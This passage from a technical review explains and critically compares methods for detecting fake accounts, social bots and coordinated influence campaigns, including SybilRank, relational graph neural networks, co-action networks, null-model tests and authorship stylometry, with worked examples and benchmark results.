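In round 2, for instance, A receives half of B's 0.5 and a third of C's 0.5, for a total of 0.417. B and D hold the same amount of trust at this point, and only dividing each account's trust by its number of friends ranks the real account above the fake one. Without that step, a fake account could rise in the ranking just by adding fake friends.

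Stopping early matters just as much. If the rounds continue, each account's trust settles at a level proportional to its number of friends. All six accounts would end up with a score of 1/14, or 0.071, and the ranking would contain no information.

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti's full network of about 11 million accounts. They spread the seeds over many communities because a real community far from every seed would also receive little trust. They then inspected samples of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that about 90% were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users reported. They estimated that the ranking would let staff find about 180,000 fakes in 570 hours of work instead of 10,300.

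Higher up the list, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, because some fakes had befriended many real users. Tuenti kept its total number of fakes confidential, so SybilRank's recall is unknown.

### When the assumption fails

SybilRank's mathematical guarantee limits the number of highly ranked fakes only in proportion to the number of attack edges, the links between fake and real accounts. *SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) points out that fake accounts can solicit many of these links.

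In the six-account example, suppose each fake befriends one real account, so that the links between the triangles are A-D, B-E and C-F. After two rounds, the fakes E and F each score 0.074, while the real accounts B and C each score 0.037.

This follows from the trust rule. Dividing the rule by an account's number of friends shows that the account's score is the average of its friends' scores one round earlier. A fake whose friends are all real people therefore receives a typical real person's score.

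*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) studied fake accounts on the Chinese network Renren. According to Cao and colleagues, that research found that 70% of the detected fakes had no links to other fakes. Tuenti was a more favourable setting because people could join only by invitation, so every fake began with a link to whoever had invited it, often another fake.

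The method can also rank real people low if they have just joined and have few friends, so Cao and colleagues left out very recent accounts. *Friend or Faux* (2020) addresses this problem on Facebook by examining whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond. Its method reached an AUC above 0.9 for users who had sent only a few requests.

*Integro* is meant to fix trust propagation itself. A classifier predicts from users' activity which real people are likely to befriend fakes, and the system gives all links to these likely victims a low weight so that less trust crosses into the fake region. Boshmaf (2016) reports up to ten times SybilRank's precision in a deployment at Tuenti. SybilRank's precision was already about 90% at the very bottom of the 2011 ranking, so the gain must come from a harder part of the list or a different set of accounts.

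### Relational graph neural networks

SybilRank averages a single number over an account's friends and uses no other information about them. A graph neural network instead averages vectors, which are lists of numbers describing each account's profile and posts, and learns from labelled accounts how much weight to give those averages.

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *BotRGCN*, applied this to Twitter, where a follow is one-way. They treated the accounts that a user follows and the accounts that follow the user as two separate types of link. For each account, one layer of the network calculates:

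*x*′ = *W*₀*x* + *W*₁*m*₁ + *W*₂*m*₂

- *x* is the account's current vector, and *x*′ is its new one.
- *m*₁ is the average vector of the accounts it follows: the sum of their current vectors divided by the number of those accounts.
- *m*₂ is the average vector of its followers, calculated in the same way.
- *W*₀, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are matrices, or tables of weights, that training adjusts. They determine how the account's own vector and the two averages affect the new vector, and every account shares them.

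A data set with more types of link, such as replies or mentions, would add another average and another matrix for each.

The separate matrices matter because an account's followers and the accounts it follows provide different evidence. Suppose each vector is a single number, where 0 looks human and 1 looks like a bot. An account scores 0.3, follows celebrities who average 0.1 and has followers who average 0.9. With weights of 0.5 for itself, 0.1 for the accounts it follows and 0.4 for its followers, its new score is 0.15 + 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.52. Swapping the last two weights would give 0.28. The model can learn during training which weights separate the labelled bots from the labelled humans.

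BotRGCN builds each account's starting vector from its biography, its posts, counts such as followers and likes, and yes-or-no settings such as whether the account is verified. The language model RoBERTa encodes the biography and posts. After one layer, an account's vector reflects its direct neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours. Feng and colleagues found that two layers worked well. A final step turns the vector into a probability that the account is a bot. BotRGCN also uses accounts without labels, since their profiles and posts help to describe the accounts linked to them.

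On TwiBot-20, a benchmark of Twitter accounts, BotRGCN reached an F1 of 0.871, slightly above the 0.855 of a random forest that used only basic account data. The graph had only 227,979 links among 229,580 accounts, so most accounts had few neighbours to average.

Later designs learn how much weight to give each neighbour. One example is the relational graph transformer (RGT) in *Heterogeneity-aware Twitter Bot Detection with Relational Graph Transformers* (2021). RGT performed best with both types of follow link and worse with a reduced graph.

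### Homophily and heterophily

Averaging over neighbours works best under homophily, where accounts link mostly to others of their own class. Bots often show the opposite, heterophily, because they follow and reply to people in order to reach an audience or to look normal. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *BotSCL*, measure this separately for each class and type of link:

homophily(*r*, *c*) = links of type *r* from class *c* to class *c* / all links of type *r* from class *c*

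Here *r* might be "following" and *c* might be "bot". The count includes only links between two labelled accounts, and heterophily is 1 minus homophily. If bots follow 100 labelled accounts and 20 of those are bots, their homophily is 0.2 and their heterophily is 0.8. High heterophily doesn't prove deliberate camouflage, because if one account in ten is a bot, bots that followed accounts at random would have a heterophily of about 0.9.

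In a simple example of this problem, every human starts with a score of 0 and every bot with a score of 1, and a simple network replaces each account's score with the average of its own score and its neighbours' scores. A bot linked to eight humans and two bots gets 3/11, or 0.27. A human linked to nine humans and one bot gets 1/11, or 0.09. The gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.18, so ordinary variation among accounts can more easily hide it.

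Wu and colleagues found that bots in TwiBot-22, the successor to TwiBot-20, were highly heterophilic for both types of follow link. When they removed links between bots and humans, the accuracy of four graph detectors, including BotRGCN and RGT, rose. This supports the view that heterophily hurts detection, but a working detector can't remove these links directly because it would already need to know which accounts are bots. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) describes HOVER, a method that removes links between classes to reduce heterophily and faces the same problem.

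BotSCL instead allows negative weights. For each neighbour and each number in its vector, the network calculates a weight between −1 and 1, so it can subtract a neighbour as well as add it. Suppose humans score −1 and bots +1. Averaging a bot with a human neighbour gives 0, which doesn't show whether the account is a bot. With a weight of −1 for the neighbour, the result is 1 − (−1) = 2, which is stronger evidence of a bot than the account's own score. Training also pulls the vectors of accounts with the same label together and pushes the two classes apart, even if the accounts aren't linked.

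*Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents BotHP, which keeps a second description of each account, ignoring its neighbours. BotHP first trains without bot labels by hiding some accounts' features and trying to reconstruct them from the neighbours. It also groups accounts that resemble each other but are far apart in the network, as members of one botnet may be. The paper reports that adding BotHP improved existing graph detectors on two benchmarks.

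BotRGCN already has some protection, because *W*₀ gives an account's own vector a separate weight. This may explain why BotRGCN's results make the handbook's claim that neighbour averaging is unsuitable for bot detection look too strong.

### Results on TwiBot-22 and newer tests

The TwiBot-22 dataset contains one million Twitter accounts and 14 types of relation. Feng, Tan and colleagues (*TwiBot-22*, 2022) used it to compare 35 detectors, most of which other groups had designed. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) still describes it as the source of the graph structure that current graph detectors need.

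Graph methods were the most accurate, with BotRGCN first at 79.7%. But a method that used only usernames still reached 70.6% accuracy while finding almost no bots, with an F1 of 0.005. A 2017 method by Kantepe and Ganiz, which uses profile and text features but no graph, had the highest F1.

Qian and colleagues published a new comparison in November 2026, and the table shows its F1 scores beside those from 2022. LightGBM is a classifier built from decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of earlier ones. CSC is Qian and colleagues' own system.

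| Method | Evidence | TwiBot-22 (2022 test) | TwiBot-22 (2026 test) | TwiBot-20 (2026 test) | MGStBot-large (2026 test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | Links, profile, text | 0.575 | 0.577 | 0.879 | 0.736 |
| RGT | Links, profile, text | 0.429 | 0.567 | 0.881 | 0.741 |
| BotSCL | Links, profile, text | – | 0.522 | – | – |
| Kantepe and Ganiz | Profile, text | 0.587 | 0.477 | 0.856 | 0.803 |
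| LightGBM | Account features | – | 0.567 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| RoBERTa | Text | 0.205 | 0.548 | 0.765 | 0.719 |
| CSC | All combined | – | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.853 |

In 2022, BotRGCN seemed far better than a text-only detector on TwiBot-22, with a lead of 0.370. By 2026 the lead was only 0.029, although BotRGCN's own score had barely changed. The choice of threshold probably explains part of this. Qian and colleagues chose each threshold on separate validation data. When they instead fixed it at 0.5 for their combined system, its F1 fell from 0.594 to 0.436, even though the underlying scores were the same. A difference that large can easily outweigh the graph's contribution.

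On the other two data sets, the graph methods beat LightGBM by about 0.03 (TwiBot-20) and trailed it by about 0.11 (MGStBot-large). BotSCL is built for heterophily, which should help in theory, but in this comparison it did worse than BotRGCN on TwiBot-22.

Feng and colleagues also removed the graph component from individual detectors to test how much the links help. BotRGCN's F1 on TwiBot-22 fell from 0.575 to 0.412, but RGT's fell only from 0.429 to 0.412. The links helped BotRGCN, although other detectors reached similar scores without them.

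Several of the models that helped to label TwiBot-22 were graph neural networks, which could favour graph detectors. But BotRGCN still led some rivals on 500 accounts that researchers had judged by hand, scoring 0.55 against 0.38 for RGT and 0.26 for a random forest on profile data. A separate test trained detectors on one community within TwiBot-22 and tested them on another, and BotRGCN had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared. This is some of the better evidence for using links, since a detector will usually be applied to communities outside its training data.

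Links also help when text is misleading. When Qian and colleagues gave bots human posts, the graph model's performance remained stable. However, the test did not change the bots' links, and operators may learn to disguise those too. The simulated botnets in *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) do this with human-like networks.

Results on LLM-driven bots are harder to interpret. On BotSim-24, Qian and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.994 using text alone, slightly above the 0.987 they reached using behaviour and comment links together. Simulated bots may be easy to recognise by their writing.

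Asking a general-purpose language model to judge accounts avoids the need for a graph, but it has worked less well so far. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta et al. (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and Mistral models a few labelled examples in the prompt. The resulting detector reached an F1 of 0.668 on TwiBot-20, about 0.2 below BotRGCN. Both model families are old by now, so this result is weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

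### The cost of collecting the graph

A profile classifier needs data only on the account being classified, while a two-layer graph network also needs data on that account's neighbours and their neighbours. If every account has 100 links, classifying one account could require the profiles and posts of about 10,000 others.

Feng and colleagues collected TwiBot-22 through Twitter's data service from 20 January to 15 March 2022. They gathered 88 million posts but only 3.7 million follow links, fewer than four per account. Tuenti, which could read its own database, had 1.4 billion friendships among its 11 million users, about 126 per account. Graph detectors built by outsiders have therefore worked with a small fraction of the links that a platform can see. With complete data, their modest lead in some tests might be larger. Investigators without access to follow lists can instead infer links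 from shared actions, such as posting the same web address.

Getting the result can also take a lot of computation. Six of the 35 methods could not handle a data set as large as TwiBot-22, and four of those six used graphs. SybilRank needs much less because it passes around one number per account. In a test on an artificial network of 160 million accounts, it finished in under 33 hours on 11 rented machines.

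## Finding groups of accounts that act together

A co-action network links every pair of accounts that did the same thing, such as retweeting the same obscure post, whether or not they follow each other. The members of a campaign should form a tightly connected group within the network. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) described a general version of this method that needs no labelled examples. Their five case studies include Twitter campaigns about US elections, the Hong Kong protests and the Syrian civil war. In each, they found coordinated accounts by comparing identities, images, hashtag sequences, retweets or timing.

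### Building and pruning the network

Most studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose the accounts and the types of action to examine. Each type is called a modality, such as retweeting a post, using a hashtag, sharing a link or replying to someone.
2. Link two accounts if both acted on the same item, usually within a set time of each other.
3. Give each link a weight that reflects how much the two accounts have in common.
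4. Prune the network by removing weak links, or accounts with few strong ones.
5. Extract groups, usually with a community detection program, which searches for sets of accounts that have more links among themselves than with everyone else.
6. Read the group's posts and profiles to work out what it is.

Before pruning, links are so common that a single one is almost no evidence of coordination. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11 million tweets from the month before the 2019 UK general election. The study kept the 5% of users who were most active in each modality and compared them within six-hour windows. Even after excluding the main parties and their leaders, it found 1.15 billion links between 61,177 accounts for mentioning the same person, which is 61% of all possible pairs. Requiring at least 48 shared mentions and a minimum weight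 reduced this to about 1.3 million links.

Pruning also removes accounts that investigators want to find. The same researchers' second data set contained accounts from a Russian operation and control accounts, which are ordinary accounts active on the same subjects. Pruning the co-retweet network removed 82% of the control accounts but also 41% of the operation's accounts.

The time limit also has large effects. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) reports that researchers have used windows from seconds to weeks and have not agreed on a standard. Short windows suit tightly scripted campaigns, while long ones also catch slower or looser coordination but include more coincidences. How operators use timing can also change. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) reports that simultaneous posts in a 2016 operation covered unrelated subjects, whereas those in a 2024 operation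 mostly pushed the same narrative.

### How much a shared item counts

Two accounts that share a link nobody else has posted have more in common than two that use a hashtag with a million users. A weight that the physicist Mark Newman proposed for networks of scientific co-authors captures this difference:

*w*(*u*, *v*) = sum of 1 / (*n*ₖ − 1) over all items *k* that both *u* and *v* used

Here *n*ₖ is the number of accounts that used item *k*. If only two accounts share a link, it adds 1/(2 − 1) = 1 to the weight between them. If 1,001 accounts use a hashtag, it adds 1/1,000 = 0.001 to the weight between any two of them, so two accounts would need to share a thousand such hashtags to match that one link. Each account that used an item has one unit of weight for it, split equally among the item's other users.

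Newman's weight ignores time, so two accounts that post a link a year apart gain as much as two that post it in the same second. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, add an exponential decay:

*w*(*u*, *v*) = sum of e^(−*β*Δ*t*) / (*n*ₖ − 1) over all shared items *k* and all time gaps Δ*t*

For each action by one account, Δ*t* is the time until the other account's next action on the same item. A larger *β* makes the weight fall faster. For example, if *β* is 0.0693 per minute, the weight halves every ten minutes. With this *β*, two accounts that are the only ones to share a link gain 1 if they post it simultaneously, 0.5 if ten minutes apart and about 0.016 if an hour apart.

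Repeated posts add to the weight. If account A posts the link at 12:00 and 12:10, and account B posts it at 12:05, there are two five-minute gaps, one from A to B and one from B back to A. Each contributes 0.71, for a total of 1.41.

The decay avoids the sharp cutoff of a fixed window, which would treat gaps of 59 and 61 seconds as completely different if the limit were a minute, but *β* still has to be chosen. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues try several values for each modality and keep the one with the highest modularity, a measure of how much denser the links within groups are than they would be if the links were random. This needs no labels, but Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) point out in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* that modularity can be high even in a purely random network. A high value therefore does not establish that the chosen *β* has revealed real coordination.

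Another common weight is cosine similarity, which is highest when two accounts used the same items in the same proportions. Rare items usually count for more in the calculation. This measure works badly for accounts with little activity. Two accounts that have each used only one hashtag have a similarity of 1 if it is the same hashtag, however popular it is. This is one reason to require a minimum number of shared actions as well as a minimum similarity.

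### Keeping modalities separate

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues build one network per modality because a retweet usually endorses a post, while a reply may attack it, so adding them together would mix different kinds of evidence. Separate networks also allow a different *β* for each modality, since their natural time scales differ. In a combined network, an operator could hide a hashtag campaign by having its accounts like or follow thousands of random users, but in separate networks this activity would not affect the hashtag evidence.

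To combine results from several modalities, an investigator can link two accounts if they coordinate in any modality (the union) or only if they coordinate in all of them (the intersection). In the UK data, Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues were left with 39,646 accounts using the union and 257 using the intersection of five modalities. For the Russian operation, the numbers were 6,921 and six. The operation had 3,293 accounts, so requiring every type of coordination would miss almost all of them.

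A multiplex network keeps each modality as a separate layer but lets a group extend across several layers, so its members need not coordinate in every one. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues compared their multiplex method with 19 alternatives, including versions of their own method limited to one modality. They used labelled data from 26 information operations. For each operation, the data included accounts that Twitter attributed to it and control accounts that used the same hashtags on the same dates.

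The multiplex method had the best average rank, 3.12, on a measure that rewards large groups containing few innocent accounts. A simpler method that links accounts for mentioning the same people at similar times was close behind at 3.38, and it did slightly better when all six measures were averaged. The multiplex groups usually contained few innocent accounts but missed some of the accounts in a campaign, probably because combining layers split some campaigns. The multiplex method's main practical advantage is that an investigator doesn't need to know beforehand whether a campaign relies on retweets, hashtags or links.

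Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, object to building time into every weight because members of one campaign may act at different times. They instead treat simultaneous posting as a separate signal, so an account can still look suspicious without it.

### Adapting the method to TikTok

Co-action methods were developed on Twitter, where a retweet leaves a clear record. On TikTok, reposts are relatively rare, and much of the content is in the sound and picture. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) looked for other signs of coordination in about 793,000 videos related to the US election, posted by 238,000 accounts in August and September 2024. They linked accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, posted in the same five-minute slots or put the same web domains in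 their descriptions. They also transcribed the speech in the videos and compared the transcripts.

To prune most of these networks, the researchers kept only the top 2% of accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for an account with strong links to other accounts that also score highly. In August, the hashtag network yielded 68 accounts whose names all began with the same presidential candidate's name. The accounts posted one after another, less than five minutes apart, and used the same hashtag sequence in 624 video descriptions. Their videos carried the same watermark, and more than a third had an AI-generated voice.

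In September, a second group posted split-screen videos with political footage on one side and unrelated material, such as chocolate-making, on the other. The unrelated half may have been meant to stop TikTok from recognising duplicates. Of the group's 68 accounts, 21 had automatically generated usernames.

Connecting accounts by shared domains produced a different network. In August it contained 16 accounts, which all promoted the same film about another candidate. These accounts used no hashtags, so they could not have appeared in the hashtag network.

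Keeping the top 2% always leaves some accounts, whether or not a campaign exists, so membership of the pruned network is weak evidence of coordination. The matching names and watermarks are better evidence because the program had not used them to select the accounts. Nobody has a list of TikTok's coordinated accounts for this period, so the study could not measure precision or recall. Not all the groups were political campaigns: one sold both Republican and Democratic merchandise, and another promoted stock-market videos.

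Some traces did not help to find coordinated accounts. TikTok users can answer a comment with a video, place their own video beside someone else's (a Duet) or add it after a clip from someone else's (a Stitch). People routinely use these features to argue about politics, and the networks built from them contained no convincing campaigns. The published version, by Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026), covers 1.35 million videos and reports the same result for these features. Transcripts also did not help in the earlier version, but the published one includes repeated speech segments among its signals.

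### The application that sent the post

Tweets used to include the name of the application that sent them, such as Twitter's iPhone app or a scheduling tool. Pote and colleagues examined these names in 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. Some operators disguised their software as a familiar product. One called an app "Twitter for I phone 0", and another imitated the name "Tweetbot for iOS" by replacing the Latin letter O with an identical-looking Greek one.

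Apps can also connect accounts that post about different subjects. Five apps with names such as "HelperT" and "T-Support" shared a pool of 12 accounts from a Russian operation. Activity on four of these apps rose and fell in the same hours, which suggests that one operator controlled them all.

A less certain link between campaigns comes from 48 apps named "erased" followed by a number, which accounts in 12 campaigns used. Pote and colleagues suspect that a posting service rented its software to several operators, but they could not check this because the apps no longer exist. Twitter itself might have given these names to apps it withdrew, in which case the names would not connect the campaigns.

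To measure how much this signal adds, they compared five existing signals, including shared hashtags and simultaneous posting, with the same five plus shared applications on the 26 labelled operations. For each signal, they kept only links stronger than chance would explain. An account's score was the largest number of signals that linked it to any one other account. Adding shared applications raised the median AUC from 0.56 to 0.64 and helped in every operation except Cuba's.

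An AUC of 0.56 is barely better than guessing, so this is a useful addition to a weak detector rather than a strong detector on its own. Outside researchers can no longer use it on new campaigns because X no longer includes application names in the data it provides.

### Similarity without coordination

Mannocci and colleagues found in their survey that researchers tend to define coordination by what their own methods measure. Some define it as users taking the same actions within minutes of one another, while Pacheco and colleagues describe a "surprising lack of independence". The similarity has to be surprising because people who act independently also share popular posts, follow the same news and go online at the same times of day. Members of authentic movements may behave even more alike.

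A study of coordination can produce a false finding if it does not compare the suspected accounts with ordinary users discussing the same subjects. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied interactions between accounts that Twitter had attributed to different governments. It reported deliberate cooperation among 13 states, with case studies of Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran, but did not make this comparison.

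Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, added that comparison. For retweets and for replies, they calculated how suspicious an account's interest in another state's operation was:

suspiciousness = (*s* / *t*) × (*s* / *p*)

Here *s* is the number of times the account retweeted the other operation, *t* is its total number of retweets, and *p* is the number of original posts by the other operation. Suppose the other operation has published 20 original posts and an account has retweeted it five times. If the account has made only ten retweets, its score is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If it has made 1,000, its score is 0.00125, because five retweets of anyone would be unremarkable among so many.

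The researchers then tested whether operation accounts from each pair of states scored higher than the matching control accounts. They did the same for shared hashtags, links, retweets and similar text. None of the 197 tests found a significant difference. Accounts from the Egypt-UAE operation and Qatar had seemed connected in the totals, for example, but the *p*-value was 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance is at work.)

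The earlier evidence for coordination between states thus disappeared once control accounts were included. Some states may still have cooperated, because the tests compared whole groups of accounts and could have missed a few collaborators among thousands.

Another way to estimate what chance would produce is a null model, a statistical description of how accounts would behave if they weren't coordinating. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, imagine a table with one row for each time an account used an item. Shuffling the items among the rows preserves each account's activity and each item's popularity but breaks any connection between particular accounts and items. They compare the real similarity of two accounts with the similarities in 100,000 random draws that approximate this shuffle.

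In the Cuban data, random accounts with ten hashtag uses each had a median hashtag similarity of about 0.2, compared with more than 0.9 for accounts with 500 uses each. Two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74, so any fixed threshold would have treated them alike. For the less active pair, fewer than 1% of random draws were as similar, so chance is a poor explanation. For the more active pair, over 90% of random draws were at least as similar.

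Silva and colleagues then combined the *p*-values for shared hashtags, links and retweets to rank accounts in nine operations. The best version's AUC averaged about 0.75, but ranged from 1.0 for one Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where it usually ranked control accounts as more suspicious than the operation's own.

### Testing the timing of a pair

Silva and colleagues test whether two accounts share too many of the same items. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä instead test whether two accounts act too close together in time on the items they share. For each pair and each modality, their test works as follows:

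1. For each shared item, measure the average time from one account's action to the other account's next action, in both directions.
2. Redraw the times at random 100 times according to a null model, and count how many random versions have an average gap no longer than the real one. If the count is *r*, the *p*-value is (*r* + 1)/101.
3. Combine the *p*-values of all the pair's shared items into one, using a standard formula called Fisher's method.
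4. Convert the combined value into a score, −ln(*p*) − 1.

Independent pairs should average a score of 0. If a pair shares one item and only two of the 100 random versions have such a short gap, *p* is 3/101, or about 0.03, and the score is 2.5. A single item can give a score of at most 3.6, so a very high score requires repeated close timing.

The result depends on what counts as chance in step 2. The paper compares four null models, which differ in how they redraw the times:

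- Uniform-modality spreads an account's actions evenly over the whole period in which anyone in the data used that modality.
- Uniform-account spreads them over the period in which that account was active.
- Account-activity keeps the date of each action but chooses a new hour from the account's usual hours on that day of the week.
- Item-virality draws new times from those at which all accounts acted on the same item.

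Suppose two strangers check the news at breakfast every day and often share the same articles. Their timing looks suspicious under both uniform models because the random versions scatter their posts over day and night. The account-activity model allows for their breakfast habit. Now suppose a football club announces a transfer at 3 p.m. and two fans share the news within a minute of each other. Their usual hours do not explain this, but the item-virality model does, because other accounts also shared the news at about that time.

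Allowing for more coincidences can also hide real coordination. If only two accounts share a link, once each, the item-virality model can draw only from their two posting times. Every random gap is either the same as the real one or zero, so *r* is 100 and *p* is 1, and the pair shows no sign of coordination even if both are bots that posted the link a second apart. Many links and posts in the labelled data have just two users, partly because the data include only a sample of ordinary accounts.

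### How strong the signal must be

Even a perfect test for pairs can't always reveal a group. The pair scores for *n* accounts can be arranged in a table with a row and a column for each account. A coordinated group of *k* accounts forms a block of higher scores whose rows and columns are unknown. The signal strength *μ* is the average score within the block, and the average elsewhere is 0.

Statisticians have studied this planted-submatrix problem in general, and Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä adapt their results to coordination. They derive two limits:

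- Information limit: the smaller of √(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)) and √2 × *n*/*k*²
- Limit for known fast tests: the smaller of √*n* / (*k* − 1) and √(2*n*(*n* − 1)) / (*k*(*k* − 1))

Detection is "impossible" below the information limit, where no test, however slow, can reduce the sum of its false-alarm and miss probabilities below 0.34. It is "hard" between the limits, where the data may contain enough evidence but the known fast tests do not find it. Detection is "easy" above the higher limit.

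For a population of 10,000 accounts and a group of 100, the calculation is:

- Information limit: the smaller of √(2 × 4.61/99) = 0.31 and √2 × 10,000/10,000 = 1.41, which is 0.31.
- Limit for known fast tests: the smaller of 100/99 = 1.01 and 14,141/9,900 = 1.43, which is 1.01.

About 5% of independent pairs have a *p*-value below 0.05. Under the paper's model, the share among the group's pairs is about 10% at a signal of 0.31 and 23% at 1.01. The group would be obvious to an investigator who knew which accounts to check, but its 4,950 pairs are among 50 million. Searching every possible group of 100 could detect weaker signals than the fast tests can, but there are more than 10²⁴¹ such groups.

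There are two fast tests. One adds up every score in the table, which works if the group is large enough to shift the total. The other, called the spectral test, calculates the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that rises when one set of accounts has consistently high scores with each other. The size of the group makes a great difference to both:

| Group size among 10,000 accounts | Information limit | Limit for known fast tests |
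|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.63 | 3.45 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 300 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

To detect a group of 30 accounts, the fast tests need a signal more than twenty times as strong as they need for a group of 300. This gives an operator a reason to split a campaign into small cells that don't coordinate with each other, although each cell then amplifies less.

In theory, combining evidence from several modalities lowers both limits. If a group coordinates equally strongly in *M* independent modalities, adding the scores multiplies the signal by *M* but the random variation by only √*M*, so both limits are divided by √*M*. With four modalities, the limits for the group of 100 drop to about 0.15 and 0.51. A signal of 0.6 in each modality, which would be hard to detect in any one of them, would then be easy to detect in the combined scores.

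Real campaigns gain less because the calculation assumes that every pair of accounts shares items in every modality. In the 26 operations, a pair typically shared items in only 1.34 of the seven modalities examined. Different parts of an operation also specialised, with some accounts coordinating their hashtags and others their retweets. A modality in which most members do not act together adds noise and little signal. Every operation that was easy to detect with combined *p*-values was already easy to detect in at least one modality.

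### Results on 26 operations

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä calculated these limits for 199 layers. Each layer is one operation's co-action network, for either a single modality or all modalities combined. They also used the spectral method to identify the accounts most likely to belong to each operation. The table shows how the results vary with the null model.

| Null model | Layers in which detection is "easy" | Median F1, all single-modality layers | Median F1, "easy" layers only |
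|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 84% | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Uniform-account | 81% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Account-activity | 54% | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Item-virality | 36% | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The limits partly predict success. In the hard and impossible layers, the median F1 was at most 0.04. But even in the easy layers it stayed below 0.5, partly because detecting that a group exists is easier than identifying its members. The theory also assumes one uniform group and independent scores for different pairs, but in practice a single very active user can affect thousands of pairs.

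The best overall median, 0.40, is only just above the 0.39 of the best method in the earlier comparison by Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues. Neither figure represents what an investigator would achieve on a new campaign, because both depend on information the investigator would not have. The spectral method used the true number of operation accounts in each layer. The earlier comparison scored whichever of a method's groups best matched the operation. Because the methods were helped in different ways, the 0.01 difference does not establish which is better.

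The two uniform models gave the highest scores, although they allow least for ordinary habits. They also made many control accounts look coordinated, which suggests that the operations were unusually easy to distinguish by timing. Perhaps this is because platforms mostly catch operations that hide their timing badly, or because the collection includes at most 100 posts per control account on each selected date but much longer histories for the operations' accounts. Either way, the 0.40 may overstate how well the method would work on careful operators.

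The most useful finding for investigators is that a dense group, a set of accounts with unusually high scores among themselves, may contain no more of an operation's accounts than expected by chance. Many studies present such a group as the result of their search. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä searched for the densest group in each of the 199 layers, then shuffled the scores to see how dense a group would arise by chance. Depending on the null model, the real group was significantly denser in 181 to 192 layers, but it contained more of the operation's accounts than chance would explain in only 84 to 143 of them.

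Merging all seven modalities did not solve this problem. The spectral method's median precision was then between 0.04 and 0.22, so most of the accounts it selected were controls. A dense group is therefore a reason to read the accounts' posts, but it does not by itself show that anyone is running them together.

These results look weak compared with the F1 of 87.3% that Ding, Han and Wang (2026) report in *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media*. Their system, ACCD, first tests whether one account's past activity helps to reconstruct another's, as a sign of influence. It then classifies accounts with a random forest, sends its least certain classifications to people for labelling, and adjusts its thresholds based on past results.

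The two evaluations differ too much for a direct comparison. The 87.3% comes from one data set about a single, well-known Russian organisation, the Internet Research Agency, while 0.40 is a median over many operations and modalities. Ding and colleagues also trained ACCD on labelled examples and tested it by cross-validation, so its training data included other accounts from the same data set. The spectral method used no labelled examples, only the size of the group. A fairer test of ACCD would train it on some operations and apply it to others.

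The ACCD paper's own figure is also open to doubt. The paper describes all 2,832 accounts in its data set as participants in confirmed operations and mentions no control accounts, so it is unclear what would have counted as a false positive. It reports a gain of 15.2 percentage points over the best competing method, but the scores, 75.8% and 87.3%, are only 11.5 points apart (15.2% is the relative gain). Later, the paper gives the full system's F1 as 91.2%.

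AMDN-HAGE, an older method, appears in both sets of tests. It models the timing of accounts' posts and sorts the accounts into hidden groups. In the ACCD paper it reached an F1 of 75.1%, almost level with the best competitor. Across the 26 operations, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues ranked it only 15th of 20 methods for finding large, pure groups. The measures differ, but this suggests that much of the gap between 87.3% and 0.40 comes from the difficulty of the test.

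## Linking sockpuppets to one hidden operator

Tests for automation and coordination detect little when one person runs two or three accounts by hand. The posts come at irregular times, the wording varies, and the group is too small to stand out in a network of shared hashtags, links and timing. Login and device records might expose the operator, but usually only the platform has them.

Investigators can compare the writing from two accounts to judge whether they share an author. They can also compare an account's behaviour with that of a known operation. A match in behaviour is weaker evidence of a single operator, because an organisation may employ many people who follow the same instructions.

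### Turning style into a similarity score

Authorship comparison relies on habits that writers seldom notice. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, compared the main ways of measuring them:

- Function words are words such as "the", "but" and "you", which people need whatever the subject. One version counts 390 words and 69 phrases such as "instead of".
- Character sequences are short runs of letters, spaces and punctuation marks. They record misspellings, word endings and habits such as a space before a question mark. Sequences that are rare in general count for more.
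- Stylometric features include sentence length and the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.
- Style embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network produces from a text. During training, the network learns to give similar lists to texts by the same author and different lists to texts by different authors.

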